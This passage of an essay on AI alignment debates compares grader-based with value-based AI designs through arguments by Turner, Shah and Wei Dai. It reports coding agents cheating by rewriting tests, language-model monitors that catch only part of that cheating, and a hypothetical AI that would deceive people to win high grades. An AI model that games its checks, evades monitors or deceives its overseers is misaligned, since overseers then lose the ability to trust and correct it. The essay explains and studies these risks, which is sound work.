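Turner's answer relies on that possibility. He thought of values as influences that take effect in particular situations, so a flaw in one of them need not matter elsewhere. If a person had an extra value that took over all their decisions whenever they saw a certain QR code, Turner expected their life to turn out much the same. But if a grader greatly overrates even one possible plan, a powerful enough search for the highest grade will select that plan.

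Shah thought this example involved the wrong sort of flaw, because he worried more about values aimed at the wrong thing than about values with a piece missing. If training rewards the thought that a plan will produce pretty, transparent rocks, the AI might later fill the universe with quartz. A very capable agent would pursue that mistaken value just as hard as Turner's actor pursues its grade.

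He also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the particular agent it grades cannot exploit its remaining errors. That standard fits the best-of-n experiments well, since Lightman and colleagues' verifier and many others improved results at the sample sizes people use. Shah and Turner disagree about whether it can hold for an agent that keeps getting smarter.

Another participant in the discussion argued that designers have to get more things right with a grader than with values. With a grader, they must build one that the actor cannot exploit and also make the actor aim at its output. With values, they only have to make the actor aim at the right thing, and the actor will then use its own intelligence to avoid mistakes. Shah agreed that this would normally favour values, but said that counting requirements is misleading if both tasks come down to evaluating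 plans accurately.

### Grading how a plan was made

Shah also replied that Turner had given the grader too little information. Suppose an AI proposes to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A grader that sees only the finished plan could easily approve something terrible. A good grader would also see the reasoning that led to the plan, and perhaps the AI's entire training history. It could then approve a plan whose consequences it cannot predict, if it could tell that the AI had made the plan for the right reasons.

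A grader of this kind could also keep the actor from becoming much more capable than the grader. It would reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without also improving the grader, and would favour plans to make the grader wiser.

This reply works only if the grader can read the AI's real reasons. The other participant agreed that this ability would make grading far safer, but thought it would be better used during training to shape what the AI wants. Otherwise the AI would still want high grades, and only an outside check that it had no wish to preserve would keep it from deceiving people.

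Shah still leaned toward graders for some purposes, because people often do not know in advance what they want an AI to value. They may want it to do a particular piece of scientific work or help them think through a philosophical question, and can judge the process even if they cannot specify the result. But by the end, he and the other participant agreed that neither design was obviously more promising.

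Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors to look for cheating in the agents' work. The monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks, which suggests that bad solutions can be hard to recognize even with a grader dedicated to the task. The agents had not been told to hide what they were doing, and agents trying to avoid detection would presumably be harder to catch.

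### Dai's comparison with people who fund charities

Wei Dai raised a different objection in the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, the first of Turner's essays. Dai pointed out that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, read many proposals, some of them written to appeal to the funders' weaknesses. The funders recognize the danger and try to make their evaluations harder to fool, but nobody concludes that selecting plans by an evaluator's score dooms the whole enterprise.

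Turner answered that the funders did not design their applicants. Some people already seek money and status, so the funders are right to make their evaluations harder to game. But he argued that someone designing a system from scratch to do good would be foolish to fill it with agents that care only about impressing the funders, especially if those agents would one day be clever enough to write out the funders' decision procedure. The system would at best waste effort on the contest between agents and funders, and at worst fail disastrously.

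Dai's comparison therefore depends on whether developers can choose their proposers' goals. Turner assumed that they can, and he did not expect ordinary training to produce grader optimizers. But the coding agents' developers presumably did not want agents that rewrite tests, and some of them got agents that do, at least on hard enough tasks. A company that buys access to such a model has no say in how it was trained, and is in much the same position as the funders.

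Hardening has limits in either case, as KataGo's developers found when new opponents got past their defences. But funders, unlike KataGo, can ask an applicant questions, turn down anything they do not understand, and stop funding a project that goes badly.

Dai did not think hardening one evaluation at a time would be enough for very capable AI. He hoped philosophers and AI researchers could work out what correct reasoning consists of, so that people and their AI systems could safely evaluate any plan, or at least know which plans are dangerous to think about.
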